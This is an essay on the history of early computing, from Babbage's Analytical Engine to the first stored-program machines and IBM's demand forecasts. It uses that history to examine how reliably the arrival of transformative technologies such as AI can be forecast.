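# What the early decades of computing teach about forecasting when transformative technologies arrive

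## The question, the terms and a chronology of early computing

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating machine in the 1830s. Electronic machines that could do such work started running in the 1940s, and VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. During this period, many people predicted when a machine would be ready, how many customers would want one, or how soon computers would think. Most of the predicted dates have now passed, so anyone can check them. That makes early computing useful to people who forecast technology, especially those forecasting when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

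Three questions matter here. Can anyone tell, before seeing the results, that talented people are working on a technology that is ready to be developed? How long did computing take to get from its first machines to software that almost anybody could use? How much of this history applies to AI?

The first of these concerns *recognition in advance*, which means identifying a productive period on evidence available at the time, before anyone knows its results. Curators at the Computer History Museum in California have more or less given up on this. *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”* (Hsu, 2016) explains that they have an informal rule: they try not to collect an object until ten years after it first became available, because they cannot properly judge its importance sooner. Governments and investors usually can't wait that long.

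Forecasters can use the history in two main ways. They can build a *reference class*, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. If ten earlier machines took twice as long as promised, the eleventh may well do the same. They can also use *trend extrapolation*, which means measuring something over time, such as processor speed, and extending the line into the future. A reference class is only as good as the choice of cases, and extrapolation helps only if forecasters know which point on the line corresponds to the event they care about.

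### What counts as arrival

The date the computer arrived depends on what counts as a computer and what counts as arriving. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, treats "Who invented the computer?" as unanswerable, and his favourite reply is Charles Babbage, with the caveat that Babbage never built his computer.

The first computer is hard to date partly because several machines have a fair claim to be first, depending on which adjective precedes "computer". Konrad Zuse's Z3, which ran in Berlin in 1941, was general-purpose but used relays, which are slow mechanical switches. Colossus, the wartime codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park in England, was electronic but did only one kind of job. ENIAC, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania completed for the US Army in 1945, was electronic and more flexible, but its operators had to rewire it for each new problem. The Manchester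 "Baby" of June 1948 kept its program in memory but never did any practical work.

For a forecaster this quarrel hardly matters. All these candidates fall within eight years of one another, and someone who had predicted in 1930 that the computer would come in about 1945 would look good under any of them. Much more turns on which stage of the technology one chooses to date. Hsu reports a scheme from Marc Weber, another curator at the museum, in which somebody conceives the idea, somebody builds a prototype that more or less works, and then the thing matures until people use it for real work. Splitting off the economic effect gives four markers of *arrival*:

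1. Complete design: someone has worked out the plan of the machine.
2. First working machine: it runs and gives correct answers.
3. General-purpose software: people can use the machine for their own tasks with programs that nobody wrote specially for them.
4. Effect on the whole economy: the technology makes a visible difference to national statistics such as output per hour of work.

By the first marker, the general-purpose computer arrived in the 1830s, with Babbage's plans for his Analytical Engine. In a 1948 speech to the Royal Society, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, the mathematician Max Newman said that those plans contained all the essential ideas of the machines then under construction, an observation he credited to his colleague Douglas Hartree. By the second marker, the computer arrived in the 1940s. By the third, it arrived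 sometime between 1957, when IBM released FORTRAN, its language for writing programs in something close to algebra, and the spreadsheet of 1979. By the fourth, it arrived only in the second half of the 1990s, when American productivity growth picked up.

Babbage's work did not significantly influence the builders of the 1940s, according to Hsu, so nobody spent the century between the first two dates developing the Analytical Engine. A fairer starting point may be 1945, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote up the plan for EDVAC, the intended successor to ENIAC. A *lag* here is the number of years between two markers. From the EDVAC plan, the lag is three years to the Baby, 34 years to VisiCalc and about fifty to the productivity figures, so the choice of marker still moves the date by decades.

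A single marker can also be hard to date. ENIAC's start as the "first working machine" could reasonably be dated to 1945 or 1948. It first ran in December 1945, then spent six months somewhere between an experiment and a working machine. Even once scientists were using it regularly, Hsu notes, the *New York Times* reported that it spent only 5% of its 40-hour week on production work. That share passed half only after ENIAC's conversion in 1948 to a new way of taking instructions.

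Historians have also changed where they end their histories of computing. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) point out that the first major history, by the computing pioneer Herman Goldstine, ended its account in the 1940s with the invention of the modern computer. That ending made sense while people saw electronic computing as a continuation of scientific calculation.

### From rewiring to software

The second and third markers differ mostly in how people gave the machines their instructions. To make the original ENIAC multiply after adding, an operator ran a wire between the adding unit and the multiplying unit. Rewiring the machine could take days, according to the University of Manchester's *The Baby*.

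A *stored-program computer* holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it can be given a new task by changing the program, without rewiring. Newman explained the mechanism in his 1948 speech by imagining memory as a row of numbered houses. Suppose the machine reads the four numbers 11, 13, 27, 4. The 4 means "add", so the machine adds the numbers in houses 11 and 13, puts the sum in house 27 and goes on to the next instruction. The instruction is itself a row of numbers, so it can also be stored in a house, and the machine can fetch it at electronic speed or even alter it. Another kind of instruction makes the machine jump to a different house if some condition holds, which lets a short program repeat itself or choose between courses of action.

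The original case for storing programs in the computer's writable electronic memory was practical. In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) describe a 1946 lecture in which Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two designers, reviewed the machine's shortcomings. Its writable electronic memory held only 200 decimal digits, while its cables and switches held the equivalent of about 7,000 more digits of program and data. Eckert argued that with a bigger and cheaper memory, there was no reason to keep the program anywhere else.

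Haigh and his co-authors also found that the phrase "stored program" came from an IBM team in 1949, and that von Neumann's 1945 report never uses the word "program". They think the phrase has done historians more harm than good, because it lumps together separate ideas about hardware, architecture and code. The converted ENIAC is hard to classify because it kept its instructions in banks of hand-set switches, which it could read but not change. It began running an 840-instruction program in April 1948, about nine weeks before the Baby ran its 17 lines. Under the strict definition it narrowly fails to qualify as a stored-program computer, so the Baby comes first. Shustek would count ENIAC, since many modern microprocessors also keep their programs in read-only memory.

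Writing programs as rows of numbers was slow and easy to get wrong. A *compiler* is a program that translates instructions written in a language people can read into the machine's own code. On most real machines of the 1940s, Newman's addition took three orders to fetch the first number, add the second and store the result. A programmer with a compiler writes something like C = A + B, and the compiler produces the three orders and chooses the memory locations.

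An *operating system* is the software that runs a computer's other programs and shares the machine among them. It loads each program, allots it memory and controls the printers and disks, so programmers don't have to write code for these tasks every time. *Time-sharing* means letting many people use one computer at once, each at a terminal. The computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Under the older practice of batch processing, users handed in a job, often as a deck of punched cards, and came back later for the output.

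*General-purpose software*, finally, is software that serves many users and tasks and wasn't written for any one of them. A payroll program that a company's staff wrote for their own use doesn't qualify, but a spreadsheet does, because it provides an empty grid that can calculate and the user can fill it with a household budget or a factory's costs. Hsu, following the historian Thomas Haigh, emphasises packaging, so that a program becomes software once somebody prepares it for people outside their own organisation. By that test, the first software may have been the packages that members of SHARE, a group of IBM customers, exchanged before they had a word for software.

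### Dates

The dates up to 1952 come mainly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and from the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*. The chronology uses the release year for FORTRAN and VisiCalc, and the announcement year for System/360, a family of IBM computers that could run the same programs.

| Year | Event | Stage |
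|---|---|---|
| 1837 | Babbage describes the Analytical Engine in a manuscript | Design |
| 1936 | Alan Turing describes a universal computing machine | Design, in theory |
| 1941 | Zuse's Z3 runs | Working machine |
| 1944 | Colossus enters service | Working machine |
| 1945 | Von Neumann drafts the EDVAC report | Design |
| 1945 | ENIAC runs | Working machine |
| April 1948 | Converted ENIAC runs a coded program | Working machine |
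| June 1948 | Manchester "Baby" runs | Working machine, stored-program |
| May 1949 | EDSAC runs at Cambridge | Working machine, stored-program |
| February 1951 | Ferranti delivers its Mark I | Commercial machine |
| 1951 | First UNIVAC delivery | Commercial machine |
| 1952 | IBM 701 | Commercial machine |
| 1957 | FORTRAN | General-purpose software |
| 1964 | IBM System/360 | General-purpose software |
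| 1973 | Xerox Alto | Working machine, personal computing |
| 1979 | VisiCalc | General-purpose software |

The commercial machines of 1951 and 1952 fall between two markers, because customers could buy a computer by then but still had to write most of the programs it ran.

### Scoring a forecast

Given a forecast and an outcome, one number can express how far apart they were. If somebody in year *s* predicts an event for year *f*, and it happens in year *a*, the *ratio of actual to forecast time* is

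(*a* − *s*) / (*f* − *s*).

A correct forecast has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 4 means the event took four times as long as expected, and 0.5 means it took half as long. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to be late. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1, which correctly shows no tendency either way. The ratio also penalizes delays more heavily on short forecasts, since a one-year slip gives a ratio of 2 on a one-year forecast but only 1.05 on a twenty-year one.

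The forecast and the outcome have to refer to the same marker. Someone in 1945 might have said that the computer would arrive in five years. If they meant a working stored-program machine, the Baby arrived after three years and they score 0.6. If they meant software for everybody, VisiCalc arrived after 34 years and they score 6.8. If they meant a visible effect in the productivity statistics, they score about 10. A historian who didn't specify the marker could use the same forecast as evidence of either pessimism or wild optimism.

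According to Ahmed (2013), in *Cambridge Computing*, Babbage obtained about £1,500 of public money for his Difference Engine, a special-purpose machine for producing mathematical tables, and undertook to complete it in three years. Because he never finished it, we can calculate only a lower bound on the ratio of actual to forecast time, by dividing the years that passed before work stopped by three. Leaving out such projects because they have no completion date would make forecasts look more accurate overall than they were.

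### Survivors and hindsight

*Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the efforts that succeeded. Suppose ten teams each promise a machine in three years. Five deliver after six years, and the other five never do. Someone who studies only the five finished machines finds that each took twice as long as promised, a ratio of 2, and concludes that forecasters should double the promised time. But someone who backed one of the ten teams at the start had an even chance of getting nothing.

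Something like this happened with computer memory. In the late 1940s engineers were considering vacuum tubes, relays, magnetic drums, tape, wire, delay lines (which store numbers as pulses travelling through mercury) and electric charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. The American company RCA was developing a memory tube called the Selectron, which both von Neumann's group at Princeton and Newman at Manchester hoped to use. It never became fully available commercially, and both places ended up using the cathode-ray memory that Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn developed. By 1953, according to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, drums, Williams and Kilburn's tubes and delay lines supplied the main memory of 93% of the sixty or so stored-program computers in operation. A historian who starts from those machines will find few of the ideas that failed, and may well miss that von Neumann,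 who was about as well informed as anyone, had been counting on the Selectron.

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was, distorts the cases that do get studied. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three forms of it: misremembering what one predicted, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They also report that a better story produces a stronger bias, so well-written histories of technology can make their readers more prone to it.

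Wes Clark designed the LINC, a small computer, for biomedical laboratories. According to a historian whom Hsu cites, he saw no significant market for such machines outside science. After personal computers became common in the 1980s, several prominent computer scientists, including Alan Kay, who had helped to invent personal computing at Xerox, began to describe the LINC as an early personal computer. That label makes it look as if a sharp observer could have seen the personal computer coming long before. Hsu says that ENIAC would also qualify as a personal computer on this reasoning, since one person could in effect borrow it.

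The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from experiments from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, which used several stories and both true and false endings, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had been told an ending to answer as if they had not, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

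These results are less secure than they once looked. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. This study is not the only evidence for the bias. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on the subject, though that count is better evidence of researchers' interest in the bias than of its existence. The main danger for forecasters is overconfidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says that people who see no surprises in the past will meet many in the future.

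If Fischhoff's second experiment is right, resolving to ignore the outcome is not enough to remove hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs recommend making people think through other explanations for what happened, which does reduce the bias. Shustek's museum relies heavily on documents from the period because pioneers' memories grow unreliable over the decades. So for each case in the history of computing, we should ask what people expected, what happened, how long it took, and what an observer could have known at the time. We should answer the last question using only evidence from before the outcome.

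## Babbage's Analytical Engine: a design without a machine

Babbage's first calculating machine, the Difference Engine, could only add. He invented it in 1822 to calculate and print mathematical tables by the method of finite differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each of these differences is 2 larger than the one before. A hand-cranked machine can therefore keep producing squares by adding 2 to the latest difference, then adding the new difference to the latest square. With more columns of wheels, it can use the same method for more complicated formulas.

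The British government paid for a full-sized version. In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, the museum curator Doron Swade puts the bill at £17,470 by 1834. For comparison, a steam locomotive built in 1831 cost £784. Work stopped in 1833, with about 12,000 of the 25,000 parts made. Babbage had promised the machine in three years and had spent ten on it, so finishing it would have taken at least 3.3 times as long as he forecast.

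### Store, mill and cards

In September 1834 Babbage began sketching a different machine, which he later called the Analytical Engine. The historian Bruce Collier (1970) traced the work through Babbage's notebooks in *The Little Engines that Could've* and found that all the machine's main principles were in place by the summer of 1836.

The engine had two main sections, the *store* and the *mill*. The store held the numbers, each on a column of forty wheels with one digit per wheel. In 1837 Babbage thought a hundred columns would be feasible. The mill did the arithmetic. Toothed racks carried numbers from the store to the mill and took the results back.

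Babbage's design used punched cards, an idea borrowed from the Jacquard loom, to control the engine. Operation cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and variable cards chose the columns. To multiply *a* by the seventh power of *x*, for instance, the operation cards would call for seven multiplications, six to raise *x* to the seventh power and one to multiply the result by *a*. For each multiplication, the variable cards would send the right pair of numbers to the mill and put the result in a free column. The same cards could work out the formula again for new numbers in the store, and a different set of cards would make the machine do a different job.

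An operation card only started a multiplication or division. It moved levers that turned a studded barrel to a particular row. The studs pushed other levers, each triggering one small movement in the mill, and the barrel then turned itself to its next row. This repeated until the operation was finished. Modern processors often break an instruction into smaller steps in much the same way.

The engine was also capable of what programmers now call conditional branching, in which the next step depends on an earlier result. When the mill subtracted a larger number from a smaller one, a carry ran off the top of the fortieth wheel and tripped a lever. That lever could send a barrel to a different row of studs, so a negative result could lead to different instructions. The cards could also run backwards to repeat a group of instructions.

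The Analytical Engine counts as a general-purpose design because it was designed to do arithmetic in any order, repeat steps and choose between them, which is enough for any calculation if there is somewhere to keep the numbers. When the store filled up, the engine was to punch the overflow onto cards and read them back later. It was not a stored-program computer, because its instructions stayed on punched cards and never entered the store.

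### What Lovelace and Babbage expected

Babbage never published a full description of the engine. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote up the lectures in French two years later. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with long notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* treats the notes as the main way his ideas reached others, since nobody ever built the machine.

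In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace saw that the engine kept its operations separate from the numbers they worked on, so it might act on anything whose parts obeyed definite rules. If someone could express the relations between musical notes as such rules, the engine might compose music. She did not know whether Babbage had ever thought of the engine this way.

She also worked out how repetition would reduce the number of cards needed. Solving ten equations by eliminating one unknown at a time requires repeating the same three operations (multiply, multiply, subtract) 330 times, and three cards could direct them all. Her longest example set out the steps for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many branches of mathematics.

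Lovelace wrote that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, to undervalue it, and that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She thought it would be useful in astronomy, where existing calculations of the moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. She thought only a working engine could settle to everyone's satisfaction whether it could handle all of mathematics. She gave no date for one, though she hoped her generation would see it built and feared that another country would complete it first.

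Babbage underestimated how long it would take to design and build the Analytical Engine. In May 1835 he announced that the plans would be finished in a few months, but in December 1870 he was still considering whether to return to an older layout. In March 1859 he expected to complete the engine in "two or at most three years," and at the age of 72 he wrote to the French emperor about the sine tables he would have it calculate first. He died in October 1871 without having assembled any significant part of it. By then, more than twelve years had passed since the 1859 forecast, over four times his upper estimate.

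### Why Babbage never built it

The traditional explanation for why the engine was never completed is that Victorian workshops could not cut metal accurately enough. Harvard's computing laboratory gave a version of this in 1946, blaming a lack of machine tools, materials and electrical circuits. Swade says no evidence from Babbage's time supports the claim about engineering.

The documents from the 1830s are largely about money and bad temper. Joseph Clement, the engineer who made the parts for the Difference Engine, stopped work in March 1833 after a dispute over payment for moving his workshop. One of Clement's former workmen, who was a candidate to replace him, told Babbage that he could finish the machine in a third of the time and for a quarter of the expense.

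In August 1834 the Treasury gave Babbage authority to proceed with the Difference Engine, but within weeks he thought of a better machine, the Analytical Engine. He told the government in 1836 that the new engine completely superseded the old one, and that even building a plain difference engine on the new principles would cost less than finishing the old one. Ministers could not work out what he wanted them to do. They gave up on the project in 1842, partly because George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had advised them that the Difference Engine was worthless.

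Lovelace insisted that the invention of the Analytical Engine had not stopped work on the Difference Engine. The dates support her, since Clement had stopped building the Difference Engine eighteen months before Babbage conceived the new machine. Collier thinks the new idea was still the main reason Babbage never resumed the work, which is also consistent with the dates.

None of this explains the fate of the Analytical Engine itself. Babbage wrote in 1838 that he had never applied for money to build it. In 1842 he went to see the prime minister, Robert Peel, apparently to propose building either the Analytical Engine or a new difference engine, but they disagreed about whether the country owed him a reward and he walked out. For more than twenty years he had no plan to build the Analytical Engine. Collier dates his intention to do so to June 1857, when he was 65. Swade says he never made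 a serious attempt. Collier and Swade may differ mainly over what counts as "serious", because Babbage ordered tools, tested alloys and had many parts made, but put very few of them together.

By then Babbage could not stop revising the design. He planned for 1,000 columns in 1857, 400 in March 1859, 1,000 in July 1863, 400 that November and 1,000 again in December. His friend Countess Teleki kept writing to beg him to build the engine instead of improving it. A member of Parliament named Warburton had already worried aloud in 1835 that one improvement after another would lead Babbage into ever greater expense.

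Collier also blames a lack of demand. Few people understood the machine, and scientists had organised their work around doing without one. Sales of the simpler difference engine offer a small test of the market. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, built three working difference engines after reading about Babbage's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first as a prototype and the other two as commercial models. An American observatory in Albany bought one commercial model, and the Registrar-General in London used the other to print actuarial tables. Since the Scheutz difference engine had only two buyers, the far larger Analytical Engine probably wouldn't have had many.

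### The machine of 1991

In 1985 the Science Museum in London began to test the argument about precision. It chose to build Difference Engine No. 2, a more economical machine that Babbage had designed between 1847 and 1849, and Swade led the project. His colleagues measured surviving parts from the first Difference Engine and found that Clement could reproduce a part to within about two thousandths of an inch. The museum's contractors used modern machine tools but, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, took care not to exceed the precision Babbage could have achieved. In November 1991 the calculating section produced its first full result, a table of 100 seventh powers.

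So precision was not an absolute barrier to Difference Engine No. 2. The Computer History Museum goes further and concludes that the machine would have worked in Babbage's day, and that politics, economics and personalities contributed as much to his failures as technology did.

The project was a weaker test of what the engine would have cost Babbage. Computer-controlled machines made the repeated parts, and engineers still had to adjust the parts by hand, to within a few thousandths of an inch, before they worked together. The assembled engine kept jamming for months. The drawings also contained mistakes, including a carrying mechanism that could not have worked as Babbage drew it. The engineers fixed all of these problems using only techniques available to him, but he would have had to pay Victorian workmen while he found the same solutions.

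The Analytical Engine would have been far more complex than Difference Engine No. 2, whose calculating section has 4,000 parts of about a thousand different designs and can only add. The store Babbage described in 1837, with 100 columns of 40 digits each, would have needed 4,000 number wheels, not counting the parts of the mill. The store he wanted in 1858, with 1,000 columns of 50 digits each, would have needed 50,000.

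He also left no plans that anyone could simply follow. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science studied what he had left and admired the idea. It expected the engine to cost at least tens of thousands of pounds, but its main objection was that nobody could be certain the engine would run with the design in that state. Babbage's son Henry finished a piece of the mill in 1910 and had it print multiples of pi, several of them wrong. Collier suspects that the Analytical Engine would have strained the technology of the 1860s less than the first Difference Engine had strained that of the 1820s, though he admits that this is virtually impossible to prove. Victorian engineers could probably have made the parts, at a price that nobody had much reason to pay, but nobody knows whether 50,000 wheels would have turned together without jamming.

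### Ludgate, the 1940s and a century's lag

In 1909 Percy Ludgate, working in Ireland, published a design for an analytical machine. Historians usually think he developed it largely independently of Babbage, although by 1914 he knew the Analytical Engine well enough to describe it at some length. Ludgate's machine also remained a design. Randell (1997), in *The Development of Computers and their History*, recalls coming across him by chance in the late 1960s while looking up references to Babbage and Lovelace. Almost none of the existing histories covered computing devices from the first decades of the century. There may well have been other designers like Ludgate who remain undiscovered, which would be another example of survivorship bias.

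The computer builders of the 1940s knew Babbage's name better than his drawings. They drew encouragement from his work, but there is little sign that anybody copied a mechanism. Howard Aiken discussed both of Babbage's engines in his 1937 proposal for the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer finished in 1944. Collier could not establish where Aiken had learned about them, or whether he learned about them before having his own ideas. The Mark I handled branching more crudely than the Analytical Engine, so Aiken had probably not studied Babbage's plans closely. In Britain, people at Cambridge and Bletchley Park talked about the engine over meals, and Alan Turing's superior named the Automatic Computing Engine in Babbage's honour.

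The lag from Babbage's 1837 manuscript to Zuse's Z3 in 1941 is 104 years. It is 107 years if the endpoint is the Mark I, and 111 if it is the Manchester Baby. The starting date is also open to argument, because Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the precise arrangement of the engine was not yet settled.

Collier estimates that the Mark I would have become feasible some time between 1924 and 1929. If so, the components for an electromechanical machine took about ninety years to arrive, and another fifteen to twenty passed before someone wanted the machine enough to get it built. A sound idea and a brilliant designer did not determine when the machine would be built while components, money or users were missing. Difference Engine No. 2 is the extreme case, making its first calculation 142 years after it was designed. Engineers could comfortably have built it for most of that time, but nobody would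 pay for it until a museum wanted to mark Babbage's bicentenary.

A reader of Lovelace's Notes could therefore have judged the design correctly and still had no idea when to expect the machine. In 1871 William Farr, the president of the Statistical Society of London, predicted that an analytical machine would be at work before many years. The 1919 edition of the *Dictionary of National Biography*, published 22 years before the Z3 ran, said that the engine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever.

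Babbage was better at forecasting other people's work than his own. In 1864 he guessed that half a century would probably pass before anyone without his papers attempted such a machine. Ludgate published his design 45 years later and Aiken wrote his proposal 73 years later, 0.9 and about 1.5 times Babbage's estimate.

The best forecast about Babbage's own project came from his brother-in-law, Wolryche Whitmore, who wrote to him in 1842 that the undertaking was never likely to reach a practical conclusion in his lifetime. This letter is easy to single out because it proved right, but Whitmore did have evidence at the time. He had seen Babbage spend years on one engine and then make it obsolete himself. He told Babbage, "you are your own rival," and did not question the machinery.

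## The first electronic computers: what builders and buyers expected, 1943–1953

Unlike Babbage's Analytical Engine, which never had a customer, ENIAC had one before it was built. The US Army wanted ballistics calculations, and between 1943 and 1945 about 200 people at the University of Pennsylvania worked on a machine to do them.

From the start, ENIAC could add two numbers in 200 microseconds, or 5,000 additions a second, according to *Early British Computers*. But its internal memory held only twenty numbers, and setting it up for a new problem meant changing several hundred plugged connections and about as many switches.

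Two plans written in 1945 proposed a stored-program computer with a large memory. Von Neumann circulated his EDVAC report in the spring. By the end of the year Turing, who had joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington, near London, had designed the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, call Turing's plan the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program computer. It included circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate of £11,200. Von Neumann's report was vaguer about hardware, and Harry Huskey, the engineer who later drew up the first detailed designs for EDVAC, said it had been no help to him.

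Neither man had a memory to put in his machine. In November 1946 a party of government electronics experts visited the NPL to discuss the ACE. *Early British Computers* reprints part of their report, which describes an elaborate paper design and adds that "the fundamental problem of storage of information has not been solved." The design was complete, but the first working machine could not be built without a memory, which nobody could yet supply.

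### The missing memory

In a 1951 BBC radio broadcast, the Manchester engineer Freddie Williams said that designers needed somewhere to store about half a million 0s and 1s, from which the machine could fetch any 20 or 40 within roughly a thousandth of a second (quoted in Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In the late 1940s, two devices came close enough to this to be useful.

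One was the mercury delay line. Williams compared it to a man with a poor memory who shouts a number at a distant cliff, waits for the echo, and shouts it again. In the device, a number entered one end of a tube of mercury as a string of sound pulses. A detector at the far end turned them back into electrical signals, and a circuit cleaned them up and sent them through again. A tube could keep hundreds of digits in circulation, but the machine had to wait for the ones it needed to reach the detector.

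The other was Williams and Kilburn's cathode-ray tube memory. An electron beam put tiny spots of charge on the screen of an ordinary tube. The charge leaked away in about a fifth of a second, so the beam had to keep reading the spots and rewriting them. The beam could go straight to any spot, which made this memory faster to read than a delay line.

The Baby was a test rig for this tube. Its main memory was a grid of 32 by 32 digits. Operators entered everything by hand from a keyboard and read the answer off a screen. On 21 June 1948 it ran a factoring program for 52 minutes. It still needed more memory and a practical way to get data in and out. By April 1949 an enlarged version was investigating prime numbers for Newman, and that June it ran for nine hours overnight without an error.

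EDSAC, at Cambridge, was the first stored-program computer to offer a regular service. Maurice Wilkes heard about the EDVAC plan at lectures in Philadelphia in August 1946 and came home determined to build something similar. He wanted a machine that university researchers could use soon, rather than the best possible one, so he chose mercury delay lines, which were fairly well understood. EDSAC ran its first program on 6 May 1949 and opened for regular use early the next year.

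EDSAC took 1.4 milliseconds to add two numbers, seven times as long as ENIAC, but it had 18,432 digits of memory, 18 times as many as the Baby, and its users could change the program by feeding in a paper tape. Anyone who measured progress only in additions per second would have missed these improvements and concluded that computers were getting worse.

The next problem was reliability. In its early days EDSAC typically ran for only minutes between failures. The solution was magnetic-core memory, which stored digits in small magnetic rings threaded on wires. Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first made serious use of it in August 1953. Wilkes told Jones that magnetic cores quickly turned memory from the least reliable part of a computer into the most reliable.

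### Why several groups succeeded almost together

In Copeland and Proudfoot's timeline, four more stored-program computers started up in 1949, at Cambridge, in Australia and at two places in the United States. Two American machines and a pilot model of the ACE followed in 1950. Including the Baby, eight started up in about two years.

The groups behind these eight inventions shared ideas and drew on the same wartime work. Several had read the same report or attended the same lectures, and Hartree carried news between the American and British projects. The British Admiralty had used delay lines to tidy up radar displays, and a physicist who had worked on them there gave Wilkes's team the construction details. Williams came from a government electronics laboratory, which also supplied surplus vacuum tubes for the Manchester machine. Lack of a workable memory had held up all the groups, so once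 two kinds existed, several machines could follow quickly.

An observer in 1946 might reasonably have predicted that somebody would have a stored-program computer within a few years, but predicting who would be first would have been much harder. EDVAC, which had the best-known plan, did not run until 1952. The most detailed plan was for the ACE, Turing's design at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The Post Office was supposed to help build it but was too busy repairing the telephone system, F. C. Williams turned down an NPL contract, talks with Cambridge failed, and Turing left in the summer of 1947. The pilot model ran in May 1950 and the full ACE not until late 1957, twelve years after the design. The first stored-program computer was built at Manchester, where Williams and Tom Kilburn had arrived in December 1946 to work on a memory tube and had the machine running eighteen months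 later.

Manchester also produced the first computer to be sold. In October 1948 the British government's chief scientist, Ben Lockspeiser, saw a demonstration of the prototype. Within days he had started a contract for Ferranti, a local firm, to build a production version "to Professor Williams' specification." Ferranti delivered it in February 1951, a few months before the first UNIVAC.

### The world market for five computers

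No recorded speech or document supports the claim that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, according to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015). A biography of Watson from the IEEE Computer Society calls the quotation "probably apocryphal." In *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"?*, Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, explains that the earliest record he had found was in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions.

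Shapiro also gives IBM's explanation. On 28 April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told the company's stockholders how IBM had tested demand for the 701, its first production computer for scientific work. Its staff took a paper plan to about twenty organisations that might want the machine. They expected orders for five and got 18.

The figure of five was a sales forecast for one model, the IBM 701, which rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The forecast covered about twenty potential customers and was too low by a factor of 3.6. InfoStory's *The IBM 701 and Software-as-a-Service* (2011) reports that a year earlier, at the 1952 shareholders' meeting, the elder Watson had boasted that IBM had ten orders for the machine within two days of a confidential announcement.

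IBM also had a forecast for the 701 that was too high. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, drawing on the younger Watson's 1990 memoir, says the men who proposed the machine after the Korean War broke out thought they could find customers for thirty. IBM made 19, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*. The figure of thirty is weaker evidence than the 1953 speech, because Watson was recalling it some forty years later and *The Entrance of IBM* gets at least one date wrong, putting ENIAC's public demonstration in 1944, before the machine was finished.

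IBM's sales forecast was much further off for its next machine, the 650, which it introduced in July 1953 for less than $4,000 a month. It originally predicted sales of 50 and ended up making nearly 2,000.

### One machine for Britain, or perhaps four

Britain had its own version of the five-computer story. Copeland and Proudfoot say that Turing's employers thought of the ACE as a national computer that could meet the needs of "the whole country." *Early British Computers* says only that Sir Charles Darwin, the NPL's director, probably thought of it this way. The plan may have reflected limited supply as much as limited demand. The experts who visited the NPL in 1946 said they could spare hardly any staff who understood the circuits, so a single machine may have been the most that Darwin could hope to get built.

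The best-known British estimate is Hartree's, which exists in several versions. In *Early British Computers*, he tells Ferranti's computer salesman in September 1951 that Cambridge, Manchester and the NPL each have a computer and that Scotland ought perhaps to have one too, "but that's about all." The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, which takes its text from Wikipedia, gives almost the same words but dates them to 1950.

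A third version comes from Vivian Bowden, who joined Ferranti in 1950 and was quite possibly the salesman. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) transcribes a lecture Bowden gave in 1969. In his version, Hartree thinks three computers, "then being built" in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. But EDSAC, the Cambridge machine, had been working since 1949, so Bowden misremembered at least that detail. Hartree probably did say something of the kind, since Bowden adds that Hartree told the story against himself for the rest of his life. The exact number, and whether he said "ever," are much less certain.

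Writers have also attributed a tiny estimate of demand to Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, but the doubt he expressed in 1955 was about whether one design could serve very different uses. Cook, in *Howard Aiken on the uses of computers, 1955*, quotes him as saying that if the same basic logic suited both differential equations and a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered." Cook takes him to mean that such a machine was impractical, not that it was impossible in theory. If so, Aiken was describing the market of the time fairly well. IBM sold the binary 701 to scientists and engineers, and designed a separate model, the 702, for offices that preferred decimal numbers. It announced System/360, which served both kinds of customer, nine years after Aiken's remark.

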